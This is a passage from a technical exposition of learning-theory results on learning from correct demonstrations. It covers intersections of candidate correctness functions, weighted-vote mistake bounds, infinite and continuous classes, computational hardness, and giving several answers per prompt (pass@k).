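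### Intersections of candidates

Hanneke and colleagues use *intersections* to explain which classes have this problem. The intersection of a group of candidates is a stricter correctness function that accepts, on each prompt, only the answers that all of them accept. It is defined on the prompts where the group shares at least one answer.

In the example, the intersection of g and an ordinary candidate accepts a single answer on each prompt, either 2 or 3, and every pattern of 2s and 3s occurs in some intersection. A learner that had to answer correctly under such an intersection would have to guess on each new prompt, even after seeing the full lists for all earlier prompts. So the intersections are not easy to learn from full lists, even though the original class is.

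The general result covers classes with finitely many possible answers, at most ℓ of them correct on any prompt. A class is *learnable* if, for every error level and confidence level, some finite number of examples is enough. That number must work whichever candidate is true and however the prompts are distributed. With demonstrations, it must also work whichever correct answers the demonstrator shows. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its candidates are learnable from full lists.

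One direction has a short proof. Suppose a learner succeeds from demonstrations, and consider the intersection of three candidates.

1. For each training prompt, take the intersection's full list and give the learner one answer from it as a demonstration.
2. All three candidates accept this answer, so the data are valid demonstrations for each of them. If the learner guarantees an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the guarantee applies under each of the three.
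3. An answer outside the intersection is wrong under at least one of the three. The error under the intersection is therefore at most 3 per cent, with at least 97 per cent confidence.

The same argument works for any group of up to ℓ + 1 candidates. We can achieve any error and confidence we want by making the original guarantee ℓ + 1 times stricter.

Groups of more than ℓ + 1 candidates aren't needed, because any set of candidates with no common answer on a prompt contains a group of at most ℓ + 1 that also has none. Any candidate in the set accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers, the set contains another candidate that rejects it. The first candidate and one rejecting candidate for each of its answers form the group. In the example, ℓ is 2 and the lists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} form such a group.

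For the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues construct a learner that keeps a collection of candidates. With high probability, the collection contains the true one, and any ℓ + 1 of its members rarely conflict, meaning that they rarely lack a common answer on a new prompt. The learner then looks for a random way of answering that has a small error under every candidate in the collection. The following calculation shows how rare the conflicts must be:

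1. Give the candidates weights that add up to 1. Suppose that on some prompt, whatever the learner answers, candidates with a total weight of at least ν reject it.
2. Draw one candidate at random according to these weights. It accepts at most ℓ answers. Draw ℓ more candidates and assign each of those answers to a different one.
3. Each of these candidates rejects its assigned answer with probability at least ν. With probability at least ν^ℓ, they all do, and then the ℓ + 1 candidates have no common answer.

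If ℓ is 3, an unavoidable error of 10 per cent may produce conflicts only 0.1 per cent of the time. To keep its error below ε, the learner must therefore make conflicts as rare as ε^ℓ. This takes on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with only about 1/ε when the learner is given full lists.

### What demonstrations cost compared with full lists

Hanneke and colleagues also show that some classes require about 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations. For ℓ = 2, their construction uses the squares of a grid as prompts and has two possible answers, 1 and 2. Each square has a *basic answer* that is always correct. The other answer is also correct, unless it is 1 and the square is in the one hidden column, or it is 2 and the square is in the one hidden row. The demonstrator always shows the basic answer, so the demonstrations contain no information about the hidden column or row.

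Suppose the grid has n columns and n rows, and the basic answers, the hidden column and the hidden row are chosen at random. On a new square, the answer 1 is wrong if the basic answer is 2 and the square is in the hidden column, which has probability 1/(2n). The answer 2 is wrong with the same probability. With n = 25, every learner is therefore wrong on 2 per cent of new squares on average. To reduce its overall error to 1 per cent, a learner must see about half of the 625 squares, which takes about 433 demonstrations.

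With full lists, the learner can find the hidden column. It answers 1 on every new square until it sees a list that contains only 2, which must come from that column. From then on, it answers 2 on new squares in the hidden column and 1 on all other new squares, so it can be wrong only on the square where the hidden column and row cross. The table compares how many examples are needed when all squares are equally likely.

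| Average error | Grid | Demonstrations (any learner) | Full lists (this learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 × 25 | at least 433 | about 36 |
| 0.1% | 250 × 250 | at least 43,300 | about 350 |

Making the error ten times smaller requires about ten times as many full lists but a hundred times as many demonstrations. In the version with three correct answers per prompt, the same reduction would require about a thousand times as many demonstrations. These are worst cases, and Hanneke and colleagues note that other classes with the same complexity can be learned from about 1/ε demonstrations.

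The logarithmic bound is also of order 1/ε² for the grid. The correct answers vary only along the hidden column and row, so there are at most n² · 2^(2n − 1) candidates, and log₂|R| is roughly 2n. The hardest grid for a given ε has n of order 1/ε, so log₂|R|/ε is of order 1/ε².

### What each kind of feedback removes

A *verdict* is feedback on whether the learner's own answer was correct. It can come with or without a demonstration. To compare the kinds of feedback, suppose there are ten prompts, so that the class with g has 1,025 candidates. On the first prompt, the learner answers 1 and the demonstrator shows 2.

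| Feedback | Candidates it removes | Left if g is true | Left if an ordinary candidate is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | those that reject the demonstrated answer | 513 | 513 |
| A verdict alone | after "wrong", those that accept the learner's answer; after "right", those that reject it | 1 | 1,024 |
| One correct answer and a verdict | all those in the two rows above | 1 | 512 |
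| The full list | those whose list for this prompt differs in any way | 1 | 512 |

The number of candidates left can be misleading. A verdict of "right" removes only g, but the remaining 1,024 candidates all accept 1 on every prompt, so the learner makes no further mistakes. The demonstration removes about half the class, but the remaining 513 candidates include g and have no answer in common on any of the other nine prompts.

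A deterministic learner that sees only demonstrations can make at least five mistakes on these ten prompts. Whenever it answers 1, the demonstrator shows 2, and whenever it answers 2 or 3, the demonstrator shows the other one. If the learner answers 1 at least five times, those answers are all wrong when g is true. Otherwise, it answers 2 or 3 at least six times, and those answers are all wrong under the ordinary candidate that fits the demonstrations. A learner that receives verdicts and starts by answering 1 makes at most one mistake.

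For each kind of feedback in the table except a verdict alone, Pour and colleagues determine the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee. More informative feedback never increases this number, and for a finite class the number is at most log₂|R|.

They do not consider learning from verdicts alone because this feedback can be very weak. If a prompt has 1,000 possible answers and only one is correct, a learner that gets only verdicts may be wrong 999 times, whereas a single demonstration would give it the answer. In the class with g, however, a verdict is more useful than a demonstration.

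Hanneke and colleagues find that, with finitely many possible answers, verdicts alone are enough to learn exactly the same classes as full lists. Their learner receives a verdict on a random answer to each training prompt, and the bound on the number of examples it needs has an extra factor equal to the number of possible answers. That factor matters little when there are three possible answers, but it makes the bound useless for essays or proofs, where almost every random text is wrong.

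A proof checker, or a user who reports a mistake, can give a model information that the demonstrations lack. But if the model trains its own checker on the same demonstrations, that checker can't determine whether 1 is correct in the class with g. The model and its checker together still learn only from demonstrations, so they can't guarantee an error below 1/3 on new prompts.

With outside verdicts, the model can imitate the demonstrator instead of testing the answer 1 itself. If it answers new prompts with 2 or 3, its first wrong answer eliminates g, because g accepts both, and the model can answer 1 from then on. If g is true, all of the model's answers are correct, though they never establish that g is true.

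### When the true function is not a candidate

So far, the class has contained the true correctness function. Pour and colleagues also study the case where it doesn't, using one repeated prompt and three candidates that accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. The correct list may change from round to round. They measure the learner's *regret*, which is its number of mistakes minus the number of rounds on which the best candidate's list differs from the correct one.

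Suppose there are 900 rounds and the demonstrator shows 1, 2 or 3 at random each time. The learner gives at least one of these three answers 300 or more times on average. Say this answer is 1. Let the correct list be {1} whenever the demonstrator shows 1, and {2, 3} otherwise. Every demonstration is correct, and the candidate that accepts {2, 3} has the wrong list on about 300 rounds. The learner is wrong with probability 2/3 when it answers 1 and with probability 1/3 when it answers 2 or 3. It makes at least 400 mistakes on average, so its regret is at least 100.

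The same argument gives a regret of at least T/9 over T rounds, so the learner's average performance stays at least 1/9 below the best candidate's. The demonstrations are random numbers from 1 to 3 whichever answer is bad, so the learner can't use them to identify the bad answer. If one of the three candidates were exactly right on every round, the best learner would make at most one mistake.

Other feedback helps far more here than demonstrations alone. With full lists, Pour and colleagues give a learner whose regret is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, for any number of rounds. With a correct answer and a verdict, they prove an upper bound on regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that bound is about 26,000, while demonstrations alone lead to a regret of at least 111,000.

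Hanneke and colleagues find the same gap for random examples. With the same three lists on a single prompt, the learner's expected error can exceed the best candidate's rate of wrong lists by at least 1/9, no matter how many demonstrations the learner has.

The softer reweighting rule has a guarantee that doesn't require a perfect candidate, but it measures the learner's mistakes by a candidate's standard. Pour and colleagues object that a candidate may fit the demonstrations well while accepting many wrong answers. For example, the learner never makes a mistake by the standard of a candidate that accepts everything, even if the learner's answers are wrong.

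Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, study a related problem in which each rule gives only one answer. For example, three rules for labelling a photograph might name the largest object, the one closest to the centre and the one nearest the camera. A label is correct if at least one rule in some unknown group gives it. One correct label then doesn't rule out any single rule, because a different rule in the group may have produced it. Shao and colleagues therefore track groups and eliminate one when none of its rules gives the demonstrated label.

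Each group defines a correctness function that accepts whatever its members answer. Ten rules form 1,023 groups, so the reweighting rule makes at most nine mistakes. The first method of Shao and colleagues, which uses a majority vote when no answer is safe, is guaranteed to make at most 637 mistakes for ten rules. They lower this bound to ten when there are only two possible answers.

These bounds require the same group to determine the correct answers on every prompt. Shao and colleagues show that one rule being right every time isn't enough, even if the only rules are "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose that on each new prompt, the demonstrator shows the answer to which the learner gave the lower probability. Let k be the answer that the learner favoured less often overall. Suppose also that only k is correct on prompts where the learner favoured the other answer, and that both answers are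 correct on the rest. Then every demonstration is correct, and a learner that always answered k would never be wrong. But the actual learner is wrong with probability at least 1/2 on at least half of the prompts, so it makes at least 250 mistakes on average over 1,000 prompts.

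## Infinitely many candidate correctness functions

The reweighting rule makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, which guarantees nothing when R is infinite. The vote can also fail to pick a winner, because if infinitely many candidates each start with weight 1, several answers can have infinite total weight.

Some infinite classes are still very easy to learn. If all the candidates accept 0 on every prompt and differ only in the other answers they accept, a learner that always answers 0 is never wrong. But if R contains every way of marking one of two answers per prompt as correct, and there are infinitely many prompts instead of 20, the demonstrator can contradict the learner forever. Because log|R| is infinite for both classes, it doesn't distinguish between them.

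For classes with finitely many possible answers, Hanneke and colleagues instead use the intersections of candidates, and measure roughly the largest number of prompts on which these intersections can disagree in every combination. They also prove that without a limit on the number of correct answers per prompt, no measure based on finite parts of the class can distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

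### Starting weights on a list

Suppose the candidates form a list r₁, r₂, r₃, … and r_i starts with weight w_i, where the weights add up to a finite total W. The learner votes and updates as before. The total weight still never rises, and the true candidate's weight still doubles with every mistake. If r_i is true, then after M mistakes w_i · 2^M ≤ W, so

M ≤ log₂(W / w_i).

When all |R| candidates have equal weight, this is the earlier bound. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version for infinite lists, which gives the first mistake bounds for learning from demonstrations with infinitely many candidates.

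If w_i = 2^(−i), the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, and the learner makes at most i mistakes when r_i is true. The following list of correctness functions reaches that limit. The prompts P_1, P_2, P_3, … arrive in order, and r_i accepts only 1 on the prompts before P_i and only 0 from P_i on. If r_5 is true, the demonstrator shows 1 on the first four prompts and 0 on the rest.

On P1, r₁ votes for 0 with weight 1/2 and all the others vote for 1 with a combined weight of 1/2. If the learner breaks the tie wrongly, the demonstration removes r₁ and every other weight doubles. Now r₂ has weight 1/2, r₃ has 1/4 and so on, so P2 produces the same tie. If the learner keeps breaking ties wrongly, it makes its fifth mistake on P5, after which only r₅ remains.

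Weights that shrink more slowly do better here. With w_i = 1/i², the total is π²/6, or about 1.64. On P1, r₁ has weight 1 and outweighs the rest combined, so the learner answers 0 and is wrong. After that, the next candidate on the list always has less weight than the later ones combined, so the learner answers 1 until P5, where it makes its second and last mistake. It would also make only two mistakes if the millionth candidate were true.

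In general, a learner can't add up infinitely many weights in every round, so the method of Kleinberg and colleagues starts with a short part of the list and extends it, for example by considering the first 2^t candidates in round t. A candidate far down the list is left out of the first few rounds, and the bound allows one extra mistake for each of those rounds.

| Position of the true candidate | Most mistakes, weights 2^(−i) | Most mistakes, weights 1/i² |
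|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 100 | 106 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,019 | 59 |

With weights 1/i², the bound is about 3 log₂ i. No weights can make the bound small for every candidate. If the weights add up to 1, at most 1,024 candidates can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, so the bound is at least 10 for all the others.

The learner also doesn't know the true candidate's position in the list, so it can't work out how many demonstrations it needs. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) gives an example in which each candidate accepts all but finitely many strings of text, and the learner has to produce strings that the demonstrator hasn't shown yet. After T rounds, some candidate on the list accepts everything the demonstrator has shown and rejects everything the learner has produced, so the learner may have been wrong all T times.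 The bound still holds because such a candidate comes late in the list. For 100 mistakes under the weights 1/i², it must be beyond position nine billion.

### Simplicity as a starting weight

A learner could base the weights on simplicity. Suppose each candidate has a description made of 0s and 1s, and no description is the beginning of another. If each candidate gets weight 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in its description, the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then makes at most b mistakes, where b is the length of the correct candidate's description, plus any made in the rounds before that candidate enters the vote. If the correct function takes 50 bits to describe, the learner makes at most about 50 mistakes, even with infinitely many other candidates.

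This guarantee doesn't give a reason to think the true correctness function is simple. It holds for every candidate, but is weaker for those with long descriptions. The length of a description also depends on the notation. The marker who accepts any valid proof has a very short description in a notation with a symbol for "valid proof", but a long one in a notation where logic has to be defined first. The demonstrations don't determine which notation is right.

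However, a poor choice of weights doesn't raise the mistake bound much. If the true candidate starts with a weight a thousand times too small, the bound rises by ten. The weights matter most at the beginning, because each mistake halves the true candidate's disadvantage.

That is true only when simplicity sets the weights in a vote. A learner that adopts the simplest consistent candidate can be wrong forever, because the candidate that accepts every answer has one of the shortest descriptions. The preference for short lists of answers counts against this candidate, which has the longest list. In the weighted vote the same candidate is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every answer's total and its weight never doubles.

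Kleinberg and colleagues quantify a similar contrast for *language generation in the limit*, where the unknown language is infinite and comes from a known list. They treat this as learning from demonstrations by taking the strings shown so far as the prompt and counting any unseen string of the language as a correct answer.

One method goes down the list and keeps to the earliest consistent languages as long as it can find an unseen string they share. It makes at most 2(i − 1) mistakes on the i-th language, which is 1,998 for the thousandth, compared with 29 for the weighted vote, but it limits how late the last mistake can come. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable on some lists, where any method whose last mistake comes about as early must make at least i − 1 mistakes on the i-th language. The weighted vote makes few mistakes, but one of them may come after a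 very long run of correct answers.

### Why one accuracy is not enough

A list can't contain every function in a class with continuous parameters. For example, a recommender might score each item by a weighted sum of its features, with d unknown coefficients. These coefficients have uncountably many possible settings, but only countably many settings can have a positive starting weight if the total weight is finite. Joshi and colleagues round the parameters to 32 bits, but they call this crude and ask for a better approach. Dewasurendra (2026) provides one for graded rewards in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*.

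The method works with the *gap function* of each reward function r,

g_r(x, y) = max over y′ of r(x, y′) − r(x, y),

which measures how much worse y is than the best answer to x. A best answer has gap 0. If one film critic gives every film at a festival an extra star, the grades change but the gaps don't, and the advice about which film to see stays the same. Dewasurendra therefore treats two reward functions with the same gaps as one. Below, all gaps lie between 0 and 1.

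A *cover* at accuracy ε is a finite set of gap functions such that every gap function in the class is within ε of some member of the set, on every prompt and every answer. For a class with d parameters, (A/ε)^d members are typically enough, where A is a constant (3 for the recommender with weighted features).

The simplest plan is to fix one ε and run the reweighting rule on the cover:

1. Turn each member h into a test that accepts an answer y if h(x, y) ≤ ε.
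2. Some member differs from the true gap function by at most ε. The demonstrator always shows a best answer, with a true gap of 0, so this member's test accepts every demonstration and the learner never removes it.
3. If this test accepts the learner's answer too, the true gap of that answer is at most 2ε. The test's weight therefore doubles whenever the learner's gap exceeds 2ε, which can happen at most d log₂(A/ε) times.
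4. In every other round the learner may still lose up to 2ε.

The learner's total gap over T rounds is at most d log₂(A/ε) + 2Tε. Reducing ε shrinks the second term but increases the first. The table gives the bound for d = 10 and A = 3, using the best ε for each T.

| Rounds | Best ε | Bound on the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0072 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000072 | 201 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000072 | 301 |

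The bound grows like d log T, and every thousandfold increase in T adds about 100 to it. The learner has to know T in advance to choose ε.

### Every accuracy in one vote

Dewasurendra removes this growth by using all accuracies together. For each j = 1, 2, 3, …, the learner takes a cover at accuracy 2^(−j−1) and turns its members into tests as before. The tests at level j split a total starting weight of 2^(−j), so the starting weights across all levels add up to 1. The learner then holds a single vote among all the tests and updates their weights by the doubling rule.

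The total weight never rises, for the same reason as in the basic rule. Each level contains one test that survives and that doubles whenever the learner's gap exceeds 2^(−j). It starts with 2^(−j) divided by the size of its cover, so

number of rounds with a gap above 2^(−j) ≤ d(log₂ A + j + 1) + j.

For d = 10 and A = 3, the gap exceeds 1/2 in at most 36 rounds, 1/4 in at most 47 and 1/8 in at most 58, however long the learner continues. Small losses can happen more often than large ones, but they cost less. To add them up, cut each round's gap into slices, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. The slice that starts at 2^(−j) is 2^(−j) wide and counts only in rounds where the gap exceeds 2^(−j). The total gap is therefore at most

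Σ_j 2^(−j) · (d(log₂ A + j + 1) + j) = d(log₂ A + 3) + 2.

With d = 10 and A = 3, this is about 48, whether there are a thousand rounds or a billion. Some dependence on d is unavoidable. Dewasurendra describes a class with d parameters on which every learner's worst-case expected total gap is at least d/2, or 5 when d = 10.

The learner must combine the tests in a single vote. If it ran a separate copy of the rule at each accuracy, the copies would produce different answers, and the argument about total weight applies only to the copy whose answer the learner gives.

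In a stress test with two possible answers and one unknown angle, Dewasurendra let an adversary pick the prompts on which the learner would lose most. Over 512 rounds and 12 settings of the true angle, the shared vote had an average total gap of 2.07. The average was 88.92 for a single cover with accuracy ε = 1/4 and 21.32 for one with ε = 1/32. Using the best single ε for each setting, chosen after seeing the results, gave 2.00. At this length, a well-chosen ε does just as well as the shared vote, but the shared vote doesn't require anyone to choose one.

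The method needs graded rewards to handle an infinite class. If every answer is either right or wrong, every gap is 0 or 1, and two different gap functions differ by 1 somewhere. A cover with ε below 1 must therefore contain every gap function in the class, so an infinite class has no finite cover. A continuous class of graded scores can be easy to cover even though the method gives no guarantee for the pass-or-fail functions made by applying an adjustable pass mark to the same scores.

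### A test on film ratings

Dewasurendra also ran the method on MovieLens 100K, which contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A standard model first summarised each film by a general popularity score and two other numbers, and each user by an arrow in the plane. The predicted rating depends on how well the user's arrow lines up with the film's two numbers. For each of the ten users with the most ratings, the learner then received everything except the angle of the user's arrow and had to recommend films.

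In each of 256 rounds, the learner chose a film from a menu of ten that the user had rated, then saw which one the user had rated highest. The test measured the learner's loss using the fitted model's scores, not the user's ratings. The user's favourite isn't always the film with the highest model score, so the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes by this standard. The learner therefore used the softer update for imperfect demonstrators.

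| Method | Mean total gap | Median total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vote | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Single estimate of the angle, corrected after each round | 7.74 | 5.49 |
| Demonstrator (highest-rated film) | 14.82 | 13.78 |

The shared vote beat the demonstrator for all ten users and the single estimate for seven. It used 4,810 tests per user, and the whole comparison took 1.62 seconds of processor time after the model was fitted. The result is also much better than the theoretical guarantee, which, with this test's settings, limits the learner's total gap to about 7.7 times the demonstrator's, plus a fixed amount.

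The learner beat the demonstrator only by the standard of a model whose form it already knew, and the true function was certain to be among its candidates. If the actual ratings defined the best film, the demonstrator would be perfect by construction. Dewasurendra calls the test "deliberately modest" and doesn't present it as a benchmark for recommenders. The test does show that the rule can run exactly on real menus with imperfect demonstrations, at least when one number is unknown.

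### What a computer can carry out

With one unknown parameter, the number of tests grows in proportion to T, and the running time grows with T². With d parameters, the number of tests can grow like T^d. For d = 10, A = 3 and 1,000 rounds, covers of the size used in the bound contain nearly 10³⁸ tests.

Some large classes allow a fast method that doesn't use weights. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* studies a learner that sees n-bit strings satisfying a hidden rule and must produce new ones. A method counts as fast if its running time per answer is polynomial in n and the number of strings seen, and its total number of mistakes is polynomial in n.

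Suppose the rule requires certain bits to have certain values, such as "the first and last bits are 1". The examples 1011 and 1001 agree on the first, second and fourth bits. Any string with the same values there would be safe, but both such strings have already appeared, so the learner has to guess. If the next example is 1101, it shows that the second bit is free, and 1111 becomes a safe answer. The example after each forced guess frees at least one more bit, so the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to n, although there are 3^n rules of this kind. Fast methods also exist for rules about whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, for rules that depend only on the total number of 1s, and for several other families.

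If standard cryptography is sound, every fast method fails on a much smaller class, made up of rules of the form "bit 3 is 1, or bit 5 is 0, or bit 8 is 1". For 100 bits there are about 1.3 million such rules with three different bits, so the reweighting rule would make at most 20 mistakes, and a computer can easily store all the weights. The hard part is finding the unseen string with the most votes among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. A random string satisfies any one rule seven times out of eight, but a learner that guesses at random keeps making mistakes.

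The proof turns a fast learner into a forger of digital signatures:

1. Suppose a fast method makes few mistakes on each rule of this form. Given examples that satisfy many such rules at once, it also makes few mistakes on the whole combination, because every wrong answer violates at least one of the rules.
2. Combinations of these rules can express any efficient check, including the check that a signature is genuine.
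3. The forger gives the learner genuine signatures as examples. After a limited number of mistakes, the learner has to produce a new one that passes the check.

Secure signatures exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes they do. Under that assumption, no fast learner for this class exists, whether or not it uses weights.

For infinite languages, the gap in mistakes between a learner with unlimited time and one with limited time can be as large as possible. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) constructs languages from an infinite table of random numbers, with a secret key that selects one row. A learner with unlimited time never makes a mistake, because it can search for a column where all the remaining possible rows have the same entry. Any learner that makes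 only a moderate number of lookups per answer can make exponentially many mistakes in the length of the key. The proof depends on a perfectly random table that everyone can consult. The paper leaves open whether natural classes of languages are this hard.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) consider finite lists of context-free grammars, the kind of rules that describe the syntax of programming languages. They show that no algorithm can compute from such a list a number of examples after which a learner can stop making mistakes. This remains true when the learner may ask a limited number of questions about which strings belong to the language.

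Dewasurendra's bound also covers reward functions computed by neural networks. For a network with p weights and L layers and gaps of at most 1, the total gap is at most

p · (log₂(1 + 4BRS^(L−1)√L) + 3) + 2,

where B limits the overall size of the weights, R the size of the input, and S how much one layer can magnify its input. With B = 100, R = 1 and 50 layers, this is about 14.5 per weight if S = 1 and 63.5 if S = 2. Rounding each weight to 32 bits gives a log₂|R| of 32 per weight, so the finer analysis isn't always an improvement. For a billion weights and S = 1, the bound is about 14.5 billion, and because the learner can lose at most 1 per round, it guarantees nothing until there are more demonstrations than that.

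Like the basic rule, the rule behind this bound would have to go through a number of candidates exponential in p and search for the winning answer. It never adjusts the weights of any one network, so it isn't a way to train one. Dewasurendra leaves open how to approximate the vote in polynomial time, except in special cases such as a single unknown parameter.

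## Giving several answers instead of one

Every learner so far has had to give a single answer per prompt, which is risky when no answer is correct under all the remaining candidate correctness functions. Suppose instead that the learner may give k answers and needs only one of them to be correct. Programming and mathematics benchmarks often use this criterion, called pass@k.

In the example with four candidates, prompt s had no safe answer after the demonstration (p, a). But each of the three remaining candidates accepts a or b on s, so a learner that gives both answers is right whichever candidate is true. Giving two answers also solves the problem that Hanneke and colleagues built around the candidate g. Every candidate in that class accepts two of the three possible answers on each prompt, so any two different answers include a correct one. A learner that gives two answers therefore has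 zero error on new prompts even before the first demonstration, while no learner that gives one answer can guarantee an error below 1/3.

### Answers that satisfy different candidates

The k answers with the most votes can be a poor choice. Suppose six candidates accept both a and a′, which are two wordings of the same solution, and four others accept only b. The top two answers are a and a′, with six votes each, but both are wrong if one of the other four candidates is the true correctness function.

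Joshi and colleagues' learner chooses its k answers greedily. It first picks the answer with the largest total weight, as in the reweighting rule for one answer. It then sets aside every candidate that accepts that answer and picks the answer with the largest weight among the remaining candidates, repeating this step until it has k answers. In the example, it picks a, then b, which together satisfy all ten candidates.

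After seeing the demonstrated answer, the learner removes the candidates that reject it. It then multiplies by k + 1 the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects all k of its own answers. For k = 1 this is the doubling rule. The larger factor is safe for the following reason:

1. Let u be the weight of the candidates that accept the demonstrated answer but none of the learner's answers. If u is above 0, the learner did not give the demonstrated answer.
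2. At each of its k steps, the learner could have picked the demonstrated answer. It picked another, which must have satisfied at least as much new weight.
3. Some of that new weight may belong to candidates that accept the demonstrated answer too. The demonstrated answer would have satisfied those candidates and also the ones that make up u. So at least u of the new weight belongs to candidates that reject the demonstrated answer.
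4. Over k steps this adds up to at least k · u, and the demonstration removes all of it. Multiplying u by k + 1 adds only k · u, so the total weight never rises.

The rest of the proof is the same as for one answer, with k + 1 in place of 2, so all k answers are wrong at most log_(k+1)|R| times. For a million candidates, the bound is 19 mistakes with one answer, 12 with two and 4 with sixteen. Halving the bound requires squaring k + 1, so repeated halving increases the number of answers from 1 to 3, then 15, then 255.

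As with one answer, no deterministic learner can do better on every class. Suppose there are 12 prompts with three possible answers each, and R contains all 3¹² = 531,441 ways of marking one answer per prompt as correct. If the learner gives two answers to each prompt, the demonstrator can always show the third, so the learner makes 12 mistakes.

### A demonstrator who is barely better than a coin flip

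Joshi and colleagues proved this for demonstrators who are always right, but did not know whether the gain would remain if demonstrators made mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma show that it does. They also find a second benefit, which appears as soon as the learner has two answers.

The example has one prompt and two answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator shows the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, and the learner has to come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy. If ε is 0.05, the demonstrator is right 60 per cent of the time and the learner must be right at least 55 per cent of the time. Flipping a coin would be right only 50 per cent of the time, so the learner has to work out which answer to favour, and its only evidence is which one the demonstrator shows more often.

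In m demonstrations, the correct answer appears about m/2 + 2εm times. Chance moves this count by about √m/2 in either direction, so the bias can be distinguished from noise only when m is at least of order 1/ε².

| Permitted gap ε | Demonstrator's accuracy | Demonstrations needed with one answer (95% confidence) | With two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | about 65 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 52% | about 1,700 | 0 |
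| 0.001 | 50.2% | about 169,000 | 0 |

A learner that gives both a and b is always right and doesn't have to estimate anything. Comparing it with the demonstrator favors the learner, because the learner is judged on the better of its two answers and the demonstrator on only one. A demonstrator who could give two different answers would also always be right.

For larger classes, Chakraborty and Ma keep the greedy selection but never remove a candidate. When answers are either right or wrong, the learner multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 + k/4 if the candidate accepts the demonstrated answer and none of the learner's. It multiplies the weight by 3/4 if the candidate accepts one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrated one. For graded rewards, Chakraborty and Ma split each grade into a series of pass marks and give each pass mark its own weight.

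With two answers, weights are multiplied by 1.5 or 0.75. If the learner is wrong and the demonstrator right in one round, and the reverse happens in another, the true candidate's weight ends up 12.5 per cent higher. With one answer, the candidates that lose weight may weigh no more than those that gain it, so multiplying some weights by 1 + γ means multiplying others by 1 − γ. The same two rounds then multiply the true candidate's weight by 1 − γ², which is less than 1. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore gradually reduce the true candidate's weight, which slows the single-answer rule.

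With k ≥ 2, the learner's mistakes exceed the demonstrator's by at most log|R| / log(1 + k/4), however many rounds there are and however poor the demonstrator is. For randomly drawn prompts, the learner's value falls short of the demonstrator's, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

(3 log|R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / m.

For a million candidates, k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes (59.8 + 9.0 + 1) / 0.05, or about 1,400 demonstrations. The table compares different values of k, again for a million candidates.

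| Answers k | Most mistakes, perfect demonstrator | Most mistakes beyond the demonstrator's, any demonstrator | Demonstrations that are enough, any demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | grows with the number of rounds | about 1.3 million |
| 2 | 12 | 34 | about 1,400 |
| 4 | 8 | 19 | about 800 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | about 500 |

The last column never falls below about 200, because k affects only the first term of the bound. A rare prompt may be missing from the sample, and if it has 2k possible answers, k guesses cover only half of them.

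The drop from 1.3 million to 1,400 exaggerates the benefit, because the first figure comes from the guarantee of Joshi and colleagues, whose constants are loose. To find out how many demonstrations a single answer requires, Chakraborty and Ma construct a class in which each prompt is a row of coin flips, one for each candidate. A candidate accepts answer 1 if its coin shows heads and answer 2 if it shows tails. The demonstrator gives the answer the true candidate accepts slightly more than half the time. To keep up with the demonstrator, the learner's policy has to agree with the true candidate more often than chance, but no policy can agree that well with more than 1/(4ε²) candidates. For ε = 0.05, a successful learner must therefore narrow a million candidates down to at most 100, and each demonstration provides information only in proportion to ε².

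By this argument, a learner that gives one answer can need at least about 200 demonstrations to reach 95 per cent confidence. That is fewer than the 1,400 that are enough for two answers, so the theory doesn't prove that a second answer saves data at this accuracy. It does prove this at ε = 0.001, where a learner that gives one answer can need 169,000 demonstrations, as in the example with a and b, while about 70,000 are always enough for two answers.

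### One policy for every candidate

These guarantees concern a single true correctness function. A developer may want one policy that keeps up with the demonstrator under every candidate, for example because users apply different standards. The same learner achieves this, but log(1/δ) in the bound becomes log(|R|/δ) because the guarantee must hold for all candidates at once. With the figures above, the required number of demonstrations rises to about 2,200 for two answers and 1,300 for sixteen.

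At high accuracy, the gain from a larger k can disappear. Chakraborty and Ma prove this with a construction that can be restated using the homework example. A textbook has several chapters with k exercises each, and each exercise has 2k possible answers. Every marker checks one exercise per chapter, accepts only one answer to it, and accepts any answer to the others. There is a marker for every combination of exercises and answers.

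If the student gives k answers to an exercise they haven't seen, the demonstrator's answer is among them with probability at most 1/2 on average. If we fix one marker in advance, a missing exercise matters only if that marker checks it. But if the student has to satisfy every marker that the demonstrator satisfies, any missing exercise matters, because some marker checks only that exercise and accepts only the demonstrator's answer. The student therefore needs to see every exercise in the chapter.

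When all exercises are equally likely, seeing all k takes on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times as long as seeing a particular one, or 3.4 times as long for k = 16. This sum grows like log k, which cancels the division by log k in the earlier bound. When ε is small compared with 1/k, the number of demonstrations is therefore of order log|R|/ε for every k ≥ 2. A second answer still avoids the 1/ε² rate, but further answers no longer help in the worst case.

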